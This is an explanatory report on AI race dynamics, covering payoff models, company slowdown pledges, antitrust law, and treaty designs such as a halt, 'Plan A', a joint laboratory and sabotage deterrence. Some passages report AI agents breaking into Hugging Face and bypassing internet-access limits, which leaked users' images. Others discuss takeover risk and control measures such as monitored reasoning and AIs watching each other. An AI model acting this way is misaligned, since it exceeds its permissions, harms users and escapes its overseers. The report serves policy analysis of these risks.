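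The remaining disagreement is about the size of the risk. Supporters of racing can argue that it would bring the enormous benefits of superintelligence sooner, and that safety researchers need powerful models to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. Tests for dangerous capabilities are also of little use if a developer is under too much competitive pressure to stop when a model fails them.

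Even perfectly aligned AI would leave dangers such as preventive war, deliberate misuse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. These add to the risk of racing, though careful development would not remove them entirely. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of over 2,700 AI researchers in which 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on the scale of permanently losing control. So experts fall on both sides of the 8% threshold, and the survey does not separate the risk that racing adds from the risk that would exist anyway.

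Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express their conclusion by changing the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. Racing alone starts at 4 points, joint restraint at 3, joint racing at 2, and holding back alone at 0. They lower joint racing to 1 because of its dangers, lower racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is doubtful, and raise joint restraint to 5 because cooperation has further benefits. The result is a stag hunt, in which joint racing also remains stable. They stress that only the order of the numbers matters, but the two sides dispute that order. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

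### Who makes the choice and who bears the harm

The models generally assume that both sides estimate the same risk. If they disagree, the more optimistic side can lead both to race. Suppose one country puts the risk of catastrophe from racing alone at 12% and its rival puts it at 3%. The cautious country would hold back if its rival did, but the rival races regardless. If a second racer raises the risk by half, the cautious country does better to race too, even though it now expects an 18% chance of catastrophe.

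This problem gets worse as more developers become able to race. If each has an independent 20% chance of judging the risk low enough to race alone, the chance that at least one does is 36% with two developers and 67% with five. Shared evidence about the risk could help, but only if the most optimistic developer accepts it.

States aren't single decision-makers either. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president faces an election every four years, so a visible technological lead may be worth more to the ruling party than reducing long-term risk. Such impatience favours racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model where firms can change speed, players who care less about the future are harder to keep to a slower pace when the danger grows with the gap between capability and safety. Companies also shape what governments see as the national interest. OpenAI, for instance, has argued that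 restrictions on copyrighted training material would hurt the United States in its race with China.

A company's incentives differ from society's. In the payoff example, a catastrophe was worth −5. A company that counted only the loss of its own business, at −1, would gain by racing against a restrained rival as long as the risk was below 25%, three times the threshold for a country that counted the full harm. Fudenberg and Koh's firms likewise count only their lost profits, and they would be easier to restrain if they also bore the losses to society.

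Adding companies can weaken restraint further. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) describes a standard result for shared harms. If *N* players divide a fixed loss equally, each bears only 1/*N* of it but keeps the whole gain from its own recklessness. This fits financial losses or damage to an industry's reputation, but it fits extinction less well because an executive's death is no smaller a loss when everyone else dies too.

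In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor also paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too. If they meant it, their companies are in a stag hunt, at least with each other. But while no agreement is on offer, these statements don't commit them to anything, and an executive in a prisoner's dilemma would have good reason to say the same.

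## Cooperation between AI companies

Companies can hold back without waiting for a treaty. They can share findings about dangers, agree on common thresholds, promise to slow down if rivals do, help a rival that is ahead, or merge with it. Helping a rival or merging would do far more to end a race than sharing findings, but a company would also have to give up far more, so rivals have more reason to doubt that it would do it.

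### What would make each promise credible

A company that finds a fault in its training methods usually loses little by telling its rivals, who can then look for the same fault in their own models. But the rivals can't see what the company has left out. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every leading developer give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would report incidents and check both the finished models and how the company trains them.

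A common threshold needs a measure that every company calculates in the same way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the tokens that actually come next, then

perplexity = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(−1/N)

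A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity.

Pachocki argues that developers can game ordinary benchmarks, but perplexity also has problems. Companies divide text into tokens differently. If one company's tokens are twice as long as another's, the same text contains half as many, and its model scores 16 where an equally good model with the shorter tokens scores 4. Companies could correct for this by measuring perplexity per character on a secret text held by an outside body. A harder problem is that perplexity misses much of what a model gains by reasoning at length before it answers, which Pachocki acknowledges, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientific officer, adds in Newsroom America's *OpenAI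 Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026) that a perplexity limit could push developers towards post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful system. A company could then stay under the limit while its models became much more capable. Anthropic prefers to compare several measures at once.

A company that promises to slow down if its rivals do doesn't have to do anything until they slow down, so the promise is easy to make and hard to believe. Two companies can both mean it and still wait for each other indefinitely. The promise would be more credible if an outsider could confirm that the rivals had slowed down and the company then had to pay a large penalty for not doing the same. Without a penalty, companies can take turns slowing down in small steps, so that none risks much before it sees the others follow.

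OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the best-known promise to help a rival. If a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and the details would be left to case-by-case agreements. But OpenAI would judge whether a rival was careful enough and likely enough to succeed, so it could always decide that nobody had met the condition.

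OpenAI has not publicly applied the clause to any rival, although in September *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the race. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. They ask for limits that all developers share, which would leave OpenAI competing. In practice the clause now does little to restrain anyone. A stronger version would let independent judges decide when the trigger was met and would give OpenAI a share of the rival's profits in advance, so that OpenAI gained from helping. The profit share would also lower what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, which would reduce the temptation to skip precautions.

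A merger needs little trust once it is complete, because the former rivals no longer control separate laboratories, but completing it is difficult. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic was heading for a valuation above $2 trillion in September while OpenAI sought funding at about $1.4 trillion. Their owners would have to agree on a price for two companies that each hope to win, and the merged company would still compete with Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI.

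### The calls to slow down in September 2026

Pressure had been building since the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that they asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Amodei and Pachocki signed it. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned of the danger to humanity.

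Amodei's essay, published on 12 September, gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and within 6–12 months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, might be able to take over the internet. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he now believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

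According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the replies all came within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right", though he had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed to be worked out.

The endorsements differed greatly in how much they committed each company to do. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies, but limits on the rate of progress would require coordination across the industry, and he thought some forms of it would need government support. Altman said that OpenAI would take in evaluators too, and that it didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety. He also ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026, saying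 that the company had too much safety work to do. That was a stronger sign of commitment than a social media post, though a company can delay a share sale and still train models at full speed. Neither Musk's reply nor Hassabis's contained a specific commitment.

On 29 September, all four companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as did Meta and Nvidia. Basu reports that the one-page text calls for four levels of checks on each company, including review by outside evaluators and supervision by an independent board. President Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. The same day, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent.

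The table sets the September commitments beside what followed. The releases come from the companies' own announcements.

| Company | Specific commitment in September | Actions by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators | Signed the accord; began work with evaluators; released Claude Fable 5.2; delayed its next large training run; adopted a 14-day wait before using new models for AI research |
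| OpenAI | Embedded evaluators | Signed the accord; paused training of its strongest models in September; released GPT-6.2 Astra; published perplexity scores; proposed shared ceilings |
| SpaceXAI | None | Signed the accord |
| Google DeepMind | None | Google signed the accord and published safety tests of Gemini 4 Argon |

OpenAI's September pause covered both training and evaluation, and the company says it put it at a real competitive disadvantage. 凤凰网, relaying TechCrunch, reports that the pause followed several security incidents. In one, an agent bypassed OpenAI's limits on internet access and used public chatbot services, which leaked users' images. Stopping after an accident shows that a company can react, which is weaker evidence than stopping in advance because of an agreed limit.

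OpenAI's proposals for such a limit are still vague. Pachocki wants developers to stay below common ceilings until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches specific milestones, but 凤凰网's *OpenAI主动提议给AI发展“限速”，警告2027年AI或开始自我加速* (2026) notes that he did not set a first ceiling or a starting date. Altman and Brockman want the ceiling to rise as confidence in safety grows, but do not explain who would enforce it. In a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

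### How much a 14-day wait slows anything

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic CEO Amodei, proposes legislation based on risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit would be a waiting period during which a developer could not use a new frontier model to improve its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he recommended 60 to 90 days, but that Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself and may lengthen this later.

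The wait delays progress by less than its own length, because research continues with older models. If a new model makes research *k* times as fast, going without it for a given time sets progress back by

delay = wait × (1 − 1/*k*)

METR, a non-profit that assesses Anthropic, found in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Even if the newest model supplied all of that help, a 14-day wait would delay progress by only about seven days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models might follow once self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each generation would then add six weeks in total, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add six to nine months. Häggström, who wants development to stop, is nearly speechless at how inadequate he finds the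 offer.

This calculation leaves out some of the wait's value. The wait applies only to capabilities research, so safety researchers could use each new model two weeks before capabilities researchers did. It would also delay capabilities research more as AI took over the work. If a new model made research ten times as fast, waiting 14 days to use it would set that research back by almost 13 days. But Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and is free to end it.

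In a larger delay, Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model back by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic also held back full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused general releases of new ones. It gave something up with these delays and made them before any accident, so they are the best evidence so far that a leading company will slow down voluntarily, at least for weeks.

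### Promises that companies have changed

Anthropic has also withdrawn a commitment in its 2023 safety policy to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that they made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. Philstar (2026) reports that Anthropic repeated this reasoning in June. It thought a worldwide slowdown would probably be good, but expected rivals to race ahead if only one company stopped. A real pause would need several companies in several countries to stop together under rules that everyone could verify.

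This is a coherent position for a player in a stag hunt. It also shows how little a company's own policy binds it, since the company could remove the promise just when competition made it hard to keep. The 14-day wait might be dropped in the same way if OpenAI were about to overtake Anthropic.

On 18 November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they are unlikely to have agreed on what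 Anthropic should do instead. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

Amodei's second essay, published twelve days later, addresses the substance of the charge. He argues that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and that its example changes other companies. He says that when recruits turn down other firms and tell them they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those firms become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and concedes that it works best for the leading company, and that the company's lead also accelerates the field.

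Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the recruiting effect is real but does more harm than good, because Anthropic draws rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Amodei himself says that a company in second place can still have some of this effect on its rivals. That weakens the case for staying in front, though it doesn't show that a company far behind would have much influence.

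### Why cryptography was easier

Anthropic and OpenAI cooperated on a narrower matter on 5 December, when their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) disclosed that unreleased models at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the American government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public. Both brought forward their own move to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses don't affect, to the first half of 2027.

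Neither company lost much ground to the other by keeping quiet, because both had made the discovery. Publishing the methods would have brought prestige, but it would also have exposed their own systems and customers, since both companies rely on the same internet as everyone else. They didn't have to invent a procedure, because security researchers have a long-standing custom of telling those who can repair a flaw before telling the public. An outsider could also check the central claim, and *The Record* reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery as new and valid.

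A slowdown has none of these advantages. Each company would lose revenue every month and could gain by secretly cheating, and the slowdown would have no natural end date. In the cryptography case, the companies restricted what they published but kept developing the models that had made the discovery. This is some evidence that companies would share warnings and withhold dangerous methods, but little evidence about whether the same companies would stop a training run. Even the secrecy might not last, because any third developer whose model found the same weaknesses could publish them.

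### The obstacle of competition law

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement between rivals to limit output as illegal in itself, because it leaves customers with less choice and higher prices. A good motive is not enough to make an agreement legal. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding by its members. The society argued that low bids endangered public safety, but the court refused to accept that competition itself could be the harm.

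Companies can legally decide on their own to slow down, but agreeing to do so together exposes them to lawsuits in which private plaintiffs can win three times their losses. Nine days after Amodei's essay, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit that accused the four companies of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. Companies therefore have a legal incentive to present every step as their own decision, even though a promise to slow down is most valuable when it openly depends on what rivals do.

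AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow down together, Law360 reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat-digging" here means incumbents protecting themselves from competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, also questioned the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The suspicion is reasonable, because leading companies that could lawfully agree on the speed of research might also agree on prices or shut out newcomers. An exemption limited to safety measures, with officials present at the talks and an expiry date, would carry less of that risk.

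Much cooperation may need no antitrust exemption. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, they can ask the Justice Department for a letter stating whether it would challenge a planned agreement. Sharing test methods or incident reports is fairly easy to defend, because it doesn't reduce what anyone sells. Slowing the release of new capabilities is harder to defend, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether this is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

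A law that imposed the same limit on every developer would avoid the problem, since the companies wouldn't have to agree with one another. Amodei's proposed waiting period could work this way. It would need a majority in Congress and probably the signature of a president who has opposed broad limits on AI, whereas companies could begin talks on safety standards at once.

### When followers catch up

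A law or agreement that binds only the leaders has a limited life. Suppose they are six months ahead and slow to half their normal speed while followers continue at full speed. The followers catch up after twelve months, in which the leaders have made six months' worth of progress. If the leaders slow only to four-fifths of their normal speed, they stay ahead for 30 months, but again the total delay is six months. In general, if the lead is *L* months and the leaders move at a fraction *s* of normal speed,

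time until followers catch up = *L*/(1 − *s*)

If we multiply this by the 1 − *s* that the leaders give up each month, we get a total delay of *L*, whatever speed they choose. They can spread the delay over more time, but they can't delay by more than their lead without falling behind.

Amodei accepts this limit for democracies as a group. If American companies slowed by more than their lead over China, he writes, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious security risk. The same limit applies within the United States. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to slow down and Meta or a new company did not, customers and investors would have a reason to move to the company still advancing.

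If the leaders slowed down, followers might slow down too, because many of them learn from the leaders' models and published methods. If the followers' pace fell to three-quarters of normal, leaders at half speed with a six-month lead would stay ahead for two years and gain a year of delay. Followers could instead speed up if staff and money moved to them. If their pace rose by a tenth, the same leaders would stay ahead for only ten months and gain five months of delay.

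Restrictions on chip exports could lengthen the lead, which is one reason Amodei wants to keep them. But he hopes for an extra year or two, and if followers keep their pace, a six-month lead can provide at most six months of that. The rest would have to come from slowing the followers too.

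## Four designs for agreement between states

When the followers are in other countries, only governments can slow them down. Governments could stop development altogether, let AI advance at an agreed speed, build the most advanced systems in one shared laboratory, or threaten to wreck any project that tries to get decisively ahead.

### A halt with no fixed end

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, sets out a detailed plan for a halt. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need official approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither. Companies could keep running their existing models.

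These ceilings are low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the proposed maximum compute, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times the maximum. Colossus 2, running at 30% of its theoretical speed, could complete the largest legal training run in under 40 minutes. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, also running at 30% of their theoretical speed, would need over six years to complete the same run.

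A limit on operations would not work for long on its own. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, then after a little over four years a run of 10²² operations, too small to need monitoring, would achieve what one of 10²⁴ achieves today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold by itself. The agreement would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or undermines the checks on members. Specialised systems such as self-driving cars would be exempt. The authors consider restrictions on research normally a bad idea, but think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research this ban would cover.

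The United States and China would lead the agreement as the first members of its executive council. The paper estimates that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in six months. If both countries paused, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years, so the halt has to cover the whole world. Other states could gain security and access to AI infrastructure by joining. A state that worked towards superintelligence anyway would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, and then whatever other means the members chose to disrupt its work.

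The halt would have no end date. Members might lift it once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems, experts agreed that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence, and governments could control misuse. Another possible condition is a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Meeting these conditions could take decades.

The authors concede that the world would forgo useful AI, that the United States would give up its lead, and that industry and financial markets would bear costs. Inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers to monitor chips and researchers. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10% risk of human extinction is intolerable. They also argue that the present race could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence, which would threaten freedom more than inspectors would.

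In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that rivals would stop, because armed forces want the capabilities, such as hacking, that a moratorium is supposed to prevent. They are criticizing a voluntary moratorium without verification, whereas this agreement includes inspections and enforcement. But inspections don't make a government want to stop. The proposal for the halt acknowledges that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to agree to it, and suggests starting with confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as concern grows.

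The length of the halt is a harder problem. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a defence of a rival design by one of its authors, cites an estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within 10 years. If the yearly risk were constant, a halt would have about a 25% chance of lasting 20 years intact and a 12.5% chance of lasting 30. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, broke down after about 30 years. The rival design's *Executive summary* concludes that building superintelligence sooner under good conditions would be better than building it later in a chaotic race.

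Supporters of a halt can answer that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and that only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Even a halt that failed after ten years would have given researchers ten years to study alignment, though its collapse could let developers start using hardware accumulated during the halt all at once. The value of those years depends on how much researchers can learn from today's models.

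The halt may also come too late in its present form. It is meant to begin before anyone trains an AI that can substantially automate AI research, because governments would then have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. By August 2026, AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision, so a halt signed now would probably need those more invasive controls.

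### Plan A, a climb under a rising ceiling

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a story about an agreement that lets AI advance slowly. In a post introducing it, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) explain that the American and Chinese governments in the story delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They call this course Plan A, and stress that they recommend it but do not predict it. They wrote it as a story because they think most AI policies prove unworkable when somebody tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the text, says in *Introducing Plan A* that America makes only wise choices in the story, while other countries behave as they naturally would.

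Daniel Kokotajlo described the plan's four principles in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Governments would prevent AI from setting off a surge in AI research. Companies would publish how they train their models but keep their dealings with customers private. Other companies and countries would catch up with the leaders. The growth in computing power would have to be reversible, so that if the agreement collapsed, everyone would return to roughly where they started.

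The table condenses the scenario's yearly chapters, as Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, summarises them.

| Year | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | Congress passes a transparency law that changes little. AI becomes the biggest election issue. |
| 2029 | China accepts an American proposal for a deal. Both declare their chips and pause new training. Most other countries join them in a "Consortium". |
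| 2030 | Research and training restart in public view. |
| 2032 | The economy grows by about 50% in a year. |
| 2034 | The world's computing power reaches 60 billion H100-equivalents. |
| 2035 | AI matches top human experts in every field, and governments stop raising its capabilities. |
| 2038–2039 | Alignment becomes a science, and people begin to trust AI systems. |
| 2040 | Regulators loosen the limits, and a careful climb to superintelligence resumes. |

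The 2029 pause uses a deliberately crude rule that inspectors can check with the tools they already have. Companies may run existing models but not train new ones. From 2030, companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba train new models under a capability ceiling. The United States and China raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount, and slow down whenever they lack high confidence that the next step is safe. Each country regulates its own companies, with no global regulator. Everyone can see everyone else's research and rules, so the regulators can negotiate until the rules match.

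Under this design, most progress comes from larger training runs rather than better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm. More computing power also lets companies use safer but less efficient methods. For example, many of today's models reason in words that people can read. A model that reasoned in its own internal code might do more with the same chips but would be harder to monitor. Governments could ban reasoning in internal code and make up the lost performance with extra chips.

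Hardware growth therefore doesn't slow down at first. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the scenario has the world's computing power growing about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, faster than in 2025, when the stock of AI chips tripled. From 2034, computing power grows between 1.3-fold and twofold a year. In the early 2030s, the transition is gradual only because governments stop AI from rapidly improving its own algorithms.

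Publishing research also weakens the motive to race, because a company gains little by inventing an improvement first if rivals can copy it as soon as it appears. This also weakens the incentive to do safety research, so the proposal would subsidise it. Open methods also let new companies buy chips and train leading models on them, until dozens of developers around the world are roughly level.

In 2035, governments stop raising the ceiling, and researchers put AI systems as capable as the best human experts to work on alignment. The researchers don't have to trust these systems at first, because the AIs run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Once people are confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over dangerous matters such as launching nuclear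 weapons, while people continue to make everyday policy. If alignment is still unsolved in 2040, the pause can continue indefinitely. A government that breaks the agreement before 2040 risks losing its newest data centres, which each side builds where the other can easily destroy them.

Alexander gives several reasons for not going more slowly. The agreement could collapse, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. A secret project could eventually catch up. Chips and algorithms may improve until small laboratories can train dangerous systems. People would also remain exposed for longer to threats that AI could help prevent, such as engineered pandemics. He concludes that governments should aim to finish within a decade or two.

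The rule for raising the ceiling is incomplete. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A explains in detail how the two sides would watch and threaten each other, but contains no procedures for making decisions. The choice of procedure could greatly affect how fast the ceiling rises. Suppose one government thinks it safe to double the computing power allowed in a training run every year, while the other would triple it. If both have to agree, the limit rises 32-fold between 2030 and 2035, compared with 243-fold at the bolder government's pace.

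Kokotajlo expects the deal to resemble the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union more than a conventional treaty, with hundreds of officials in constant contact. That alliance shows that governments can work closely without trusting each other. But the two countries were fighting a common enemy, and their cooperation broke down soon after they beat it. Plan A would need officials to keep agreeing for eleven years about a danger that their countries might judge very differently.

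Another gap is who would own the companies. A reader of the launch post doubts that governments convinced of the danger would leave superintelligence to private companies, and suggests they would take the companies over. Plan A's dozens of competing developers might then become branches of a few governments.

The authors think Plan A is unlikely. They put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox, while Hamamoto found a range of 3–15% in one of the plan's supplements. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has since changed his estimate. The table shows how the supplement compares Plan A with other courses. The range in the last column covers five authors. The other figures are estimates by one of them, Eli Lifland, of what would happen if governments or companies attempted each course from early 2029. Takeoff here means the time from AI that automates coding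 to AI capable of taking over the world.

| Course | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-full-speed race | 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |
| Leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| Regulation within the United States | 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| American sabotage of Chinese projects | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
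| Plan A | 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than the other options in the table. Even so, Lifland estimates that an attempt at Plan A would end in a takeover more than a quarter of the time, and gives it a 42% chance of leading to a great future. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts that chance at 95% if governments carry out the plan well for ten years. It gives only a 50% chance for a ten-year slowdown that relies on crude limits on computing power, so on these estimates, how governments use the time matters about as much as getting it.

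Forethought's strongest objection is that Plan A builds up an enormous amount of hardware. It estimates that the world would have about 100 times as much computing power in 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much in 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a software-driven takeoff about five times as fast. A takeoff that would have lasted a year in 2030 would therefore last about two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. The plan would do the most harm if it removed a shortage of computing power that would otherwise have prevented a software-driven takeoff.

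Forethought instead suggests freezing the construction of data centres and chip factories, then letting AI improve slowly through better algorithms. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* replies that algorithms would leak to secret projects, whereas governments can physically guard chips. Plan A also relies on both sides destroying their new data centres if the deal fails. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer overall, but points out that governments could add chips later if progress through algorithms went badly, while they would be very reluctant to destroy chips their economies had come to depend on. This is a good argument for starting with a freeze, especially since Plan A's build-up is meant to be reversible.

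### One shared laboratory

States could build the most advanced AI together instead of watching one another's companies. The idea resembles the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it. Supporters of a joint AI project often cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, or Intelsat, an international consortium that began launching communications satellites in the 1960s.

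Members of the joint project would contribute money, chips and researchers, share the results, and agree not to train the most advanced systems anywhere else. This removes the race among them. If two equal members would each get half the value of superintelligence, whichever country's engineers made the breakthrough, neither could take anything from the other by hurrying, but both would suffer if haste caused a catastrophe. They might still want medical cures or economic growth sooner, but they would no longer have to cut safety tests short for fear that the other would get there first.

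A "CERN for AI" would have to include the strongest rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China would not sit idle while the United States built superintelligence in a secret desert compound, which satellites could easily find and missiles easily hit. If China were a partner, an attack would destroy its own investment. But Hendrycks and colleagues note that policymakers have shown less interest in such a joint project than in a national one.

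The laboratory would be easy to monitor, because everyone would know where it was and could send staff. But *5 Plan A scenarios* predicts that governing it would be difficult, because members would have disputes and be strongly tempted to smuggle improved algorithms home. The project could expel a member for smuggling, but the member would keep what it had taken. Members would also still need to search one another's territory for hidden chips and deal with countries that never joined.

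A joint project concentrates power as well as computing power. Hosting the site would be valuable, since the host country could seize it, but the voting rules would matter even more. Each CERN member has one vote, whereas Intelsat gave members votes in proportion to their investment, which at first left the American member with a majority. Forethought cites figures that give the United States 80% of the world's computing power before Plan A, China 8% and everyone else 12%. Votes in proportion to those shares would give the United States outright control of superintelligence, while one vote per country would let a group of small states overrule both superpowers. Neither arrangement is likely to satisfy Washington and Beijing, so each would probably demand a veto.

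Vetoes would protect the members from one another but not from the laboratory's staff, a few of whom might understand and control its systems far better than the governments that owned it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends regular reports to those in charge, protection for whistleblowers, and clear risk thresholds beyond which development must stop. Technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause. The project could still abandon rapid development if it proved unsafe, and would plan from the beginning for the world after AGI. These rules would make it harder to hide a problem, but the members would still have to enforce them against people about to become extremely powerful.

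The strongest objection is that everything would depend on one laboratory. If its system were misaligned, there would be no independent project of similar strength to expose or contain it. *5 Plan A scenarios* leaves open whether this is much worse than Plan A. Plan A's developers would publish and copy one another's methods, so a flaw in a popular method could affect all of them at once. But they would still be separate organisations with reasons to look for flaws in one another's work.

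Pooling chips would also make a takeoff faster unless the members agreed on a speed limit. At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most computing power together had about 3.6 times as much as OpenAI alone. By the AI Futures Project's estimate of how computing power affects takeoff speed, a takeoff that took a year at OpenAI would take about five months with the five developers' combined chips, and about two and a half months with all the AI chips in the world.

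The members of a joint project would also have to decide who may use the superintelligence once it is built, and for what. CERN has no comparable decision to make and can keep studying particles for as long as its members pay. If the joint project's members left the decision until the system existed, they might start competing again just when the winner had most to gain.

### Deterrence through sabotage

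Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, think states can restrain one another without a treaty. They call their design Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear stand-off of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rivals would be in danger whether it controlled the resulting system or lost control of it. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a state that expected this would not try.

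MAIM limits bids for dominance, not AI in general. The clearest case is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Any state that can disable the leading projects takes part without having to join anything. For now, that means mainly the United States and China. Separate controls on chips and models would keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and hostile small states.

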